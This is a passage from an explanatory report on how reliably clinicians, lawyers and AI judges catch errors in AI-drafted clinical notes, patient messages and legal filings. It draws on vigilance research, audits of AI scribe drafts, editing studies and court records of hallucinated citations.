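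*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a larger trial, in which wrong AI answers misled pathologists in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. The comparable figure for Chanda's dermatology study is 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. Both totals include cases where the AI was right, so the percentages depend on the model's accuracy as well as the reviewers' vigilance. A very accurate model with inattentive reviewers could also score 0.2%. The trial is good evidence that the combination of model and pathologists worked, but it doesn't give a catch rate.

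### Law students and fact-checkers

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check real debt cases against a list of legal requirements. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Students who also saw an AI's recommendations, with quotations from the case file, were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. This is the nearest evidence to an equivalent of Biro's experiment for lawyers, but the researchers planted no errors. An equivalent would put invented citations into AI-drafted briefs and count how many the lawyers found.

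That study suggests AI can help reviewers at a gate, but the researchers' audit of past cases suggests the gate itself lets errors through. Of 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused, and another 32% had errors that called for an amended filing first. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and have more than a dozen requirements to verify, and reviewers in a hurry miss errors whether or not a machine wrote the document.

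The closest comparison for editors is an experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which people judged factual claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. When the AI's verdict was correct, people who saw only the evidence it had gathered were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without this help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, so the evidence did no harm. Some fuller forms of assistance helped more when the AI was right but did more harm when it was wrong, and brought no overall gain. Participants judged single claims, whereas an editor checking an AI summary must also notice what the summary leaves out.

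Both fact-checking figures come from claims on which the model had low confidence. An organisation might well route such items to a person, but that person won't necessarily judge them independently. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the model's output on low-confidence items adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

### Fatigue, rarity and trust

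Psychologists have three main explanations for these misses, and each rests on a classic experiment that predates generative AI.

Attention declines over time. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about one jump in six in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians' attention declined in a similar way because most of the drafts were fine. But the physicians worked at their own pace and reviewed only 18 drafts, while Mackworth's subjects had to keep up with the pointer for two hours. Placing the same error early for some reviewers and late for others would test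 this explanation.

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. This prevalence effect is separate from fatigue. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. People who seldom find anything give up searching sooner and become less willing to say they have found something.

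The effect also appears in data labelling. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one experiment, they missed more than half the targets when 10% of items contained one. Pooling several people's judgments, which usually reduces errors, did not help in that condition.

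Suppose each of three reviewers independently misses 55% of errors. If the organisation holds a draft only when a majority objects, it will miss 57% of errors, slightly more than one reviewer would alone. If it holds the draft after a single objection, it will miss only 17%, but it will also raise more false alarms. So when errors are rare, a second or third reviewer helps only if each reviewer can stop the release alone.

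*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a classic experiment on automation bias. Participants monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that alerted them to events and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, people who had it missed the event about 41% of the time. People without the aid missed only 3% of the same events, although both groups had the same gauge readings. Unlike Qazi's design, this one includes an unaided group. The gap between the two groups is hard to attribute to wrong information, because the aid had given no alert.

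Fatigue, the rarity of errors, and trust in the software probably act together in real pre-release review. A doctor signing the thirtieth note of the day is tired, rarely finds an error, and has learned that the software is usually right. The experiments can't show how many missed errors each cause accounts for, though the remedies would differ. Shorter sessions, for example, help with fatigue but don't change how much reviewers trust the software.

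### Does a better model weaken the gate?

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses the prevalence effect to argue that people will miss a larger share of a model's errors when the model is more accurate. It also cites a theoretical result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors without letting more errors through, as Wolfe's figures show when converted into missed targets per 1,000 images.

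| Images with a target | Share of targets missed | Targets missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

When targets became rare, the searchers missed a much larger share of them, but the number missed fell by more than 90% because there were so few to miss. At 1% prevalence, the searchers found only 7 targets in 1,000 images. If text behaves the same way, a better model is still an improvement, but checking its output is less useful.

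Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reaches a less optimistic conclusion without assuming that reviewers' attention lapses. In his model, a reviewer looks for an error until looking further would take more time than it is likely to save. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. An escaped error takes *c* minutes to deal with later, and a caught one takes *R* minutes to fix. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts is above κ/(c − R).

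With Lijo's example values (κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10), that threshold is about 0.85%. The formula then gives the following results for a reviewer who knows the true error rate.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

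Between 20% and 1%, the better model saves 15 minutes a draft but doesn't reduce escaped errors, because the reviewer uses the whole improvement to work faster. This is sensible only if *c* includes everyone's losses.

More errors escape if the reviewer overestimates the AI's accuracy. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are lets through ten times as many, provided the true rate is high enough that even this reviewer does some checking. With the same example values, the reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes a draft but loses 33.5 minutes once the later effects of the extra errors are counted. An organisation cannot rely on a vendor's score on other documents to show that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold. To be 95% confident of that, it would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

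There is little direct evidence. Biro and Dratsch each used a single error rate, and Qazi compared flawed advice with perfect advice, so none of them can show how the catch rate changes as a model improves. The labelling experiments varied the error rate, but the participants weren't reviewing drafts. Lijo varied the error rate given to the reviewer, but the reviewer was an AI that could check nine figures in each AI-drafted brief against company filings. When told the true error rate, it checked more figures as the rate rose, although it switched abruptly between checking nearly all of them and nearly none. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

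That result supports the idea that a reviewer's beliefs about the model can matter more than their ability to find errors. It is weak evidence about people, who don't normally receive an exact error rate and a set penalty for each mistake. The fall in catch rate is well established for visual search and likely for reviewing text, but these experiments can't provide a reliable estimate of its size.

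An increase in volume can also outweigh the benefit of a better model. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency whose applications triple because AI makes them easier to write. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

### Programs as reviewers

Programs can also act as gates, and researchers can test them with many more planted errors than they can test people with. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because different systems missed different errors. The seven that all of them missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by objecting to everything.

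Fox and colleagues tested whether AI judges could detect errors in clinical notes. They built 495 pairs of notes, each a clean note and a copy with one fact removed, added or altered, and asked the judges to score both against the transcript of the consultation. A judge succeeded if it scored the flawed copy lower, which guessing would achieve half the time. Across eight judge setups, the success rate was 79–94% for added or altered facts and 50–63% for omissions. The physicians in Biro's study showed no such gap between omissions and other errors.

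Rewording the instructions didn't fix this. It helped to have the program first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which turns a vague question about missing content into many specific ones. One version caught 24.6% of the omissions with false alarms on 2.7% of clean notes, and another caught 36.9% with false alarms on 6.2%. These catch rates are close to the physicians', although the tasks were different. Neither version was reliable when the note left out the main statement of a fact but mentioned the fact elsewhere.

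The same settings produced very different results on real notes from commercial scribes. The second version flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of the notes in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong. Some of the flags in this second group may have been correct, since real notes leave out more than the carefully repaired notes in the test. Still, a hospital that set its filter using the planted errors would have held nearly half of its apparently good notes for review.

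### What simulations leave out

The human experiments have a similar problem. Errors appeared in 22% of Biro's drafts, 30% of Dratsch's later suggestions and half the cases in Qazi's flawed set. If consequential errors are rarer in practice, the prevalence effect suggests that reviewers will catch a smaller share of them than in the experiments.

A doctor responsible for a real child may read a draft more carefully than one in a simulation, where a wrong reply harms nobody, so Biro's catch rate could be too low. But the same doctor may also be answering messages between appointments, with less time than the average of 12.5 minutes per case that Qazi's physicians had. It's not obvious which effect is larger.

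Reviewers should catch more errors when they know the patient. Biro's physicians were reading about patients they had never met, whereas a clinician who signs a scribe's note was at the visit and may remember an allergy that the note omits. This advantage is greatest just after the visit and probably smaller for someone signing a day's notes in the evening. It is also much smaller for a covering doctor who answers a colleague's messages.

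Habit is the hardest thing to simulate because each experiment covers only a small part of what would be months of use. In Dratsch's study, the steep drop in accuracy came after ten correct suggestions, and a doctor who has approved a thousand good notes has far more reason to trust the next one. Long use could also have the opposite effect if people learn which mistakes their software tends to make and look for them, but a single session can't show which effect occurs.

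An organisation could measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in its own drafts. Before release, software would remove any planted errors the reviewers missed. With 100 planted errors, the organisation would know the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. However, planting would make errors more common, so reviewers might catch a larger share during the test than they normally do.

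## Audits of AI-drafted clinical notes and how they are edited

Measuring the catch rate in a working clinic, where nobody has planted the errors, requires counting the errors in the scribe's drafts and then checking which remain after the clinician signs. Researchers have made a reasonable start on counting the errors in drafts. Most of the evidence on which errors remain is about how much clinicians edit, which is a poor guide to how many errors they catch.

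### What physicians found in their own drafts

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 clinic notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports how the physicians rated a sample of these drafts. The team asked each physician to rate 20, but most rated fewer, so the sample came to 356 drafts, or 4.7% of the total. The physicians looked for four types of error and scored each one from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

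| Type of error | Drafts with this error | Drafts where it was potentially serious (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

An accidental inclusion is something said during the visit that the scribe misattributed or shouldn't have put in the note. In one draft, the scribe attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient. Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious. The errors that the physicians scored 4 or 5 included a false statement that the patient had diabetes, an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which nobody had proposed, and the omission of a discussion of weight loss and fatigue.

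Of the drafts audited, 19 (5.3%) contained a potentially serious error. At that rate, about 400 of all 7,545 drafts would have had one, or 13 per physician over the two months. If reviewers caught a third of these errors, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did, they would have signed about 270 notes with such an error, compared with about 40 if they caught 90%. The pilot doesn't show which estimate is closer.

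With a sample of this size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, rather than exactly 5.3%. The physicians also rated the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, without checking them against a recording. The count therefore excludes any errors they didn't notice, which are the ones most likely to remain in the signed note. On the other hand, an omission was anything the physician would have included in the note, so some omissions may be matters of taste. The physicians were volunteers, and AI scribes have probably changed a good deal since the summer of 2024.

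### What an unedited note can show

The scribe's vendor also measured how much the physicians edited the notes, although technical problems limited the measurement to 960 notes. The physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

A clinician might leave a note unedited because the draft was correct or because they signed a faulty draft without reading it, so the 143 unedited notes (15%) are not evidence of either careless review or good drafts. Physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so a careful reviewer could have left far more than 15% unedited. If serious errors were as common in the 143 notes as in the rated sample, about eight of them had one.

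Heavy editing is also hard to interpret. The ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot had no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 of their notes that had editing data. There were only three of them, and they were presumably changing the wording or layout to suit their own preferences. By contrast, correcting a wrong dose may mean changing one word in a note of several hundred.

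Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes over time to detect changes in physicians' vigilance. This takes little extra work because the vendor already collects the data, but the share would also rise if the software improved. To tell whether a rise came from better software or less careful review, a hospital would need another measurement, such as planted errors or an audit against recordings.

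### One draft in three, or nearly all of them

A more recent audit used transcripts, so it didn't depend on memory. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. None involved a real patient. Fifty-seven were UK clinicians' consultations with actors, 45 were simulated US visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 drafts.

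AI models did nearly all the counting. Claude Opus 5 went through every draft 12 times, looking for a particular kind of failure on each of 11 passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and a model from another company then compared each candidate error with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so at all. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, with at least one in 177 of the 565 drafts (31.3%). Many were repeats, and the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

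The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medications. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor relying on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In a telephone consultation, two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place. In another case, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as applied.

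Some errors may have been caused more by the test setup than by the software. The scribes had no access to a patient record, so they sometimes invented a name, sex or date that a hospital's system would have supplied. Without those two classes of error, the share of drafts with a verified failure falls to 24.8%.

The instructions to the reviewing models made a much bigger difference. The researchers compared four ways of reviewing 115 of the drafts, which contained 1,295 candidate errors.

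| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Drafts with at least one accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model alone, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Less strict model alone, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, same instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

In the same set of drafts, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on what counted as an error. A vendor's error rate is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which definition was used. A hospital that put the 97% into the cost formula along with the average loss from a serious error would greatly overestimate the value of review, because the 97% includes less serious errors.

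The panel's strict standard probably excludes some errors that clinicians would want fixed. A physician among the researchers and an independent clinician checked samples of the results without knowing the panel's verdicts. They agreed with 32 of the 33 accepted findings, but also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be errors. This suggests that 31% is too low. It could also mean that clinicians tend to agree when shown a supposed error, since these two agreed 45 times out of 46.

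Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of drafts, similar to the 18% found at UC Davis. The two audits counted very differently, so the similarity is mildly reassuring at best.

The researchers work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI. Its business benefits from both of their main findings, that drafts often contain errors and that an error rate depends heavily on how it is measured. They say they used none of the company's commercial products in the measurements, and they have published the findings, the prompts and the code. They haven't published the notes or named the scribes, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't check the figures for each product.

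All of these errors were in drafts that no clinician had edited, so the audit describes the notes as they are before clinician review. Some errors should be easy to catch. For example, a doctor who has just made a telephone call knows that there was no examination, and only has to read the line that describes one. Others, such as "yesterday" changed to a precise date, are easier to miss.

### Notes that people write

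People also make mistakes in notes, but neither audit compared the AI drafts with notes written by people. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration made that comparison in a study summarised in UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The researchers gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, who included physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases.

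*AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (epocrates, 2026) reports a gap between AI and human notes of as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale. NEJM Clinician notes that two of the recordings had accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. The Hospitalist reports that the AI scribes had particular trouble with the noise and the masks. The largest gaps may therefore reflect poor audio more than a typical visit.

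The human note-takers also had an advantage over working clinicians because they could write from a recording without seeing patients at the same time. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a small outpatient trial that compared AI notes with clinicians' own notes for the same appointments. Across 18 pairs, the AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but scored slightly lower for accuracy. In emergency medicine, the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a comparison of 710 visits in which AI notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children.

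Small differences in these scores may not mean much. All the comparisons except the emergency one used versions of the same rating scale. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two people used that scale to rate 220 emergency notes, and their scores correlated at only 0.07. Averaging scores from several raters helps, and a 23-point gap is unlikely to be noise, but a 2.5-point gap across 18 pairs could be.

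*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan et al., 2025) compared AI notes with physicians' notes on the same visits. Raters found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. All of the researchers had ties to the AI scribe's vendor. Still, if the 20% figure is even roughly right, ordinary notes also contain many unsupported statements, and normally only the author checks them before release. A hospital that reviews AI drafts carefully could therefore end up with better notes, even if the drafts are worse than what its doctors used to write.

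### What clinicians change

The University of California, Irvine has kept both the AI drafts and the signed versions of tens of thousands of notes, and its researchers have compared them in several ways. Clinicians mostly deleted text from the drafts. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, counted medical terms in 71,173 pairs of draft and signed note sections. Everyday terms such as "high blood pressure" fell by 28.1% from draft to signed version, and clinical terms fell by 29.1%. Clinical terms would have increased if clinicians had mainly been replacing everyday terms with clinical ones.

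Clinicians also add a good deal. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports totals for 62,811 section pairs, which average 3.4 sentences deleted, 2.6 inserted and 0.8 replaced per section. Some of the inserted sentences must be repairing omissions, but the totals don't show how many.

Of the 207 Irvine clinicians with enough notes to classify, Cho and colleagues found only four who made essentially no changes to the terms the researchers counted, while 28 made very large changes. Never changing a draft, the crudest form of rubber-stamping, therefore seems to be rare there. But Biro's experiment showed that a clinician can edit a draft and still miss an error in it.

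In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) manually sorted 713 edits from 200 notes by content. An edit could belong to more than one category.

| Subject of the edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medications | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
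| Everyday or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Many of the edits look like real corrections. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg, and another changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit. Clinicians do find errors at this gate, and some matter. But the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, and they had no recordings, so they couldn't tell whether the draft had been wrong or whether the signed note was right. Errors that clinicians overlooked don't appear in the data.

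*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 of the clinicians, who also had reasons to edit correct drafts. Seventeen mentioned accuracy, 25 mentioned billing or legal requirements, and 26 wanted a more professional or shorter note. Some edits fixed serious mistakes, such as a spouse's transplant that the scribe had attributed to the patient. Others were meant to protect the clinician, though an edit log would count them the same way. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" in case the diagnosis turned out differently.

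Editing can also introduce terms that stigmatise patients. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched the Irvine notes for such terms and found them in about 21% of the draft sections. The share was higher after clinicians had edited the drafts.

### A gate with a transcriptionist

The strongest evidence that a gate can work comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reports that 63.6% of notes had at least one clinically significant error before human review and 7.8% did afterward. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes by O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites these figures and attributes the reduction to human review.

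The study covered 217 notes that 144 physicians at two US health systems dictated in 2016. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording, playing the audio repeatedly and at different speeds, and checked unclear passages against the patient's record. They compared all three versions of the note with that transcript. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care.

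| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speech recognition | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The review's summary does not make clear that two people did the checking, a transcriptionist and then a physician. The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the physicians removed about half of the remainder. These are net figures, because a reviewer can also introduce errors. Of the 121 notes that went from having a significant error to having none, 106 did so at the transcriptionists' stage.

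Physicians saw only the errors that transcriptionists had missed, which were presumably harder to spot, and most of the notes they received had nothing important wrong with them. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that physicians are much worse at checking. But some of them seem to have barely looked. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a row of question marks and underscores for the physician to fill in, which anyone reading the sentence would have noticed. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still had these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

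Physicians signed the notes a median of 23 hours after the transcriptionist had finished, and other staff could view the unsigned notes in the meantime. Anyone who relied on a note before it was signed had only the transcriptionist's check as a gate.

Clinics with an AI scribe have usually kept the physician's review and dropped the transcriptionist. The two jobs differ in ways that affect how many errors are caught. A transcriptionist could listen to the recording while reading, but a clinician signing an AI note often relies on memory. Many scribe products delete the audio, and O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable for privacy where it is appropriate. Checking was the transcriptionist's whole job, so divided attention was not much of a problem. Nor was the rarity of errors, since nearly two thirds of the drafts contained an important one.

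Speech recognition and AI scribes make different kinds of errors. Speech recognition produced "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial high resolution anoscopy", and "defined homeopathic provider" for "to find a homeopathic provider". These errors are odd enough to notice, whereas an AI scribe's mistakes tend to appear in well-formed sentences. A transcriptionist could also check the text against the physician's exact words, but a summary of a conversation leaves out most of what was said, so a reviewer has to judge whether the omissions are appropriate.

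But a transcriptionist wasn't at the visit, so they can't tell that a doctor misspoke or that a patient nodded when asked about allergies. This supports keeping the clinician's review and adding a second checker before it, but it doesn't suggest that the clinician alone would match the 2018 result.

I.M. Matters (2025) describes a programme at a Massachusetts health system in which AI drafted clinical notes and a remote human scribe reviewed and finalised them. The study's main outcomes were working time, late notes and financial productivity, so it doesn't show whether the scribe caught more errors than a clinician would have.

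### A disclaimer that review removes

Some legal rules depend on whether a person has reviewed the text, and such rules can affect how carefully that person reads. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to say so in the message and explain how to contact a human. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

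The exemption gives clinics a reason to have a person look at each message, and even a mediocre review stops some errors. But the law sets no standard for how thorough the review must be. A clinic that thinks the disclaimer puts patients off can remove it with a quick approval, and a more careful review brings no further benefit under the exemption. The unedited notes at UC Davis show how hard it would be to prove afterwards that the provider hadn't read the message.

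If the review is weak, patients lose the disclaimer and gain little in return. Under AB 3030, the faulty replies that got past the physicians in Biro's study could have gone out without a disclaimer, as long as the physicians had read them. The loss matters more when the patient could have noticed the error. Someone who has taken the same medicine for years may well question a wrong name or dose, especially if reminded that AI wrote the message. A parent who doesn't recognise the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis can't correct bad advice about it even with a disclaimer, so catching the error depends almost entirely on the physician.

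A rule could remove the clinic's incentive to give token approval by requiring a message to disclose both that AI drafted it and that a named clinician reviewed it. But the clinic would also lose one of its reasons to arrange a review at all, which could be worse for patients who can't spot errors themselves.

### Following an error to the signed note

The 2018 study could measure what the gate caught because it had the recording, the draft and the signed note. Each study of current scribes lacks at least one part of that comparison. UC Davis has data on how physicians rated the drafts and how much they edited them, but no count of errors in the signed notes. Fox and colleagues compared drafts with transcripts, but no clinician signed the notes. The Irvine researchers compared drafts with signed notes but didn't check either against the audio.

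To follow the same errors through a current system, an audit would need to keep the recordings, with the patients' consent, until after the clinicians had signed the notes. Auditors would list the errors in each draft, then check whether each one remained in the signed note and whether the clinician had introduced new ones. The clinicians should work at their normal speed without knowing which notes the auditors would choose. Fox and colleagues name a study of what clinicians catch at realistic review speed as an obvious next step for their own collection. That study would be cheaper, but it would probably underestimate what clinicians catch in their own notes, because they would be checking notes on consultations they hadn't attended.

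The audit could be done with about 1,900 drafts. At the error rate in the UC Davis pilot, these would contain about 100 potentially serious errors, enough for a useful estimate of the catch rate. The 31 physicians in that pilot produced four times that many drafts in two months.

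## Court records of AI errors in legal filings

AI errors are better documented in legal filings than in signed medical notes, where audits of AI scribes could not count the errors that remained. When a judge finds that a brief cites a nonexistent case, the judge often writes a public decision about it. Together, these decisions document errors that reached the court, and many also record who noticed the mistake and what the lawyer did next.

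The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). As Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Judge P. Kevin Castel of Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Castel wrote that a fake opinion is not "existing law", which Rule 11 requires as the basis for a legal argument. Appeals courts now quote that statement to other lawyers.

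### How Charlotin compiles the database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025 because there was little data on how often AI invents legal material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details.

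Charlotin includes a decision if the court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. He makes an exception for some rulings in which people suspect that the judge used AI. Each entry lists who used AI, the tool if known, the type of error and any penalty. He records invented cases, false quotations, misstatements of real cases and reliance on overturned cases.

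A French news headline put the total number of cases involving AI errors in legal filings at 160 on 1 July 2025. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports 712 by December, with five or six new cases a day. Robert gives a total of 2,334 for 23 November 2026. But the number of new cases has been falling.

| Period in 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
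| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
| Fourth quarter, to 23 November | 117 |

At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases. The real figure will probably be higher, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. The total minus the 1,390 cases in the table leaves 944 from before 2026, which is 232 more than he had in December 2025. Six new cases a day throughout that December would account for only 186 of these, so he probably found some of the rest late. Late additions may reduce the apparent fall, but it would take a great many to erase it.

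Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, but the evidence on models is mixed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports no consistent fall in how often successive GPT models invented citations, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. However, GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and a model that can search a database of real cases can cite those instead of inventing its own.

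The errors may also have become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a February 2026 opinion by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If lawyers are now misquoting or misstating real cases instead of citing invented ones, the database will record fewer errors even if the number in court filings hasn't fallen.

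### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The lawyers' cases are better evidence of how trained reviewers perform as a gate, because each error got past someone with legal training, a professional duty to check and usually a subscription to a legal database. People representing themselves may have had none of these.

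In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined the US entries up to October 2025. She counted 160 cases involving self-represented people and analysed 114 involving lawyers. Of the 129 law firms and government offices in those 114 cases, half were solo practices and 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers.

Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would fill much of the list even if every firm made errors at the same rate. Small firms may still check less carefully, since a solo lawyer has no colleague to act as a second reviewer, but a fair comparison would require knowing how many AI-assisted briefs firms of each size file.

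Courts identified the tool in only 34 of the lawyers' cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18, and AI tools from Westlaw, a legal research service, appeared in six. Lawyers evidently still need to check the output of specialised products.

### A register without an error rate

An error enters the database only if the judge notices it or someone else brings it to the court's attention, the court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. If a lawyer discovers an invented case and quietly withdraws the brief, the error may never appear there.

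Some lawyers don't check the other side's citations, even though they are expected to be good at catching errors because they gain from discrediting the brief. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a Minnesota case, the plaintiff's lawyer had not checked the citations in the defendant's brief because he thought he already had the winning argument. In a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the judge had found false citations in a motion and was drafting an order about them, but waited to see whether the other side would repeat them. According to the court, the opposing lawyers did not, but they flagged only one non-existent quotation.

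The number of AI-assisted filings is also unknown. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share flagged by an AI-text detector rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. This is good evidence that AI use rose but a weak estimate of how much, because detectors are unreliable. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%, and detectors also flag human writing, particularly that of non-native English speakers.

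Clio, which sells software to law firms, calculates in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* that there has been one documented hallucination per 41,000 US cases since the start of 2023, based on about 955 US entries and roughly 40 million cases. Clio acknowledges that this includes only the errors someone caught. The figure is also not the error rate of AI-assisted work, because most of those cases may have involved no AI.

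The database's 955 entries are consistent with very different error rates for AI-assisted filings, as two hypothetical scenarios show. Clio puts the number of filings in those cases at about 200 million. If 5% of them used AI and half of all the errors reached the database, about one AI-assisted filing in 5,200 had an error. If 1% used AI and one error in 100 reached the database, the rate would be about one in 21. A law firm that wants a value of *p* for the cost formula will therefore have to audit its own drafts.

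### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

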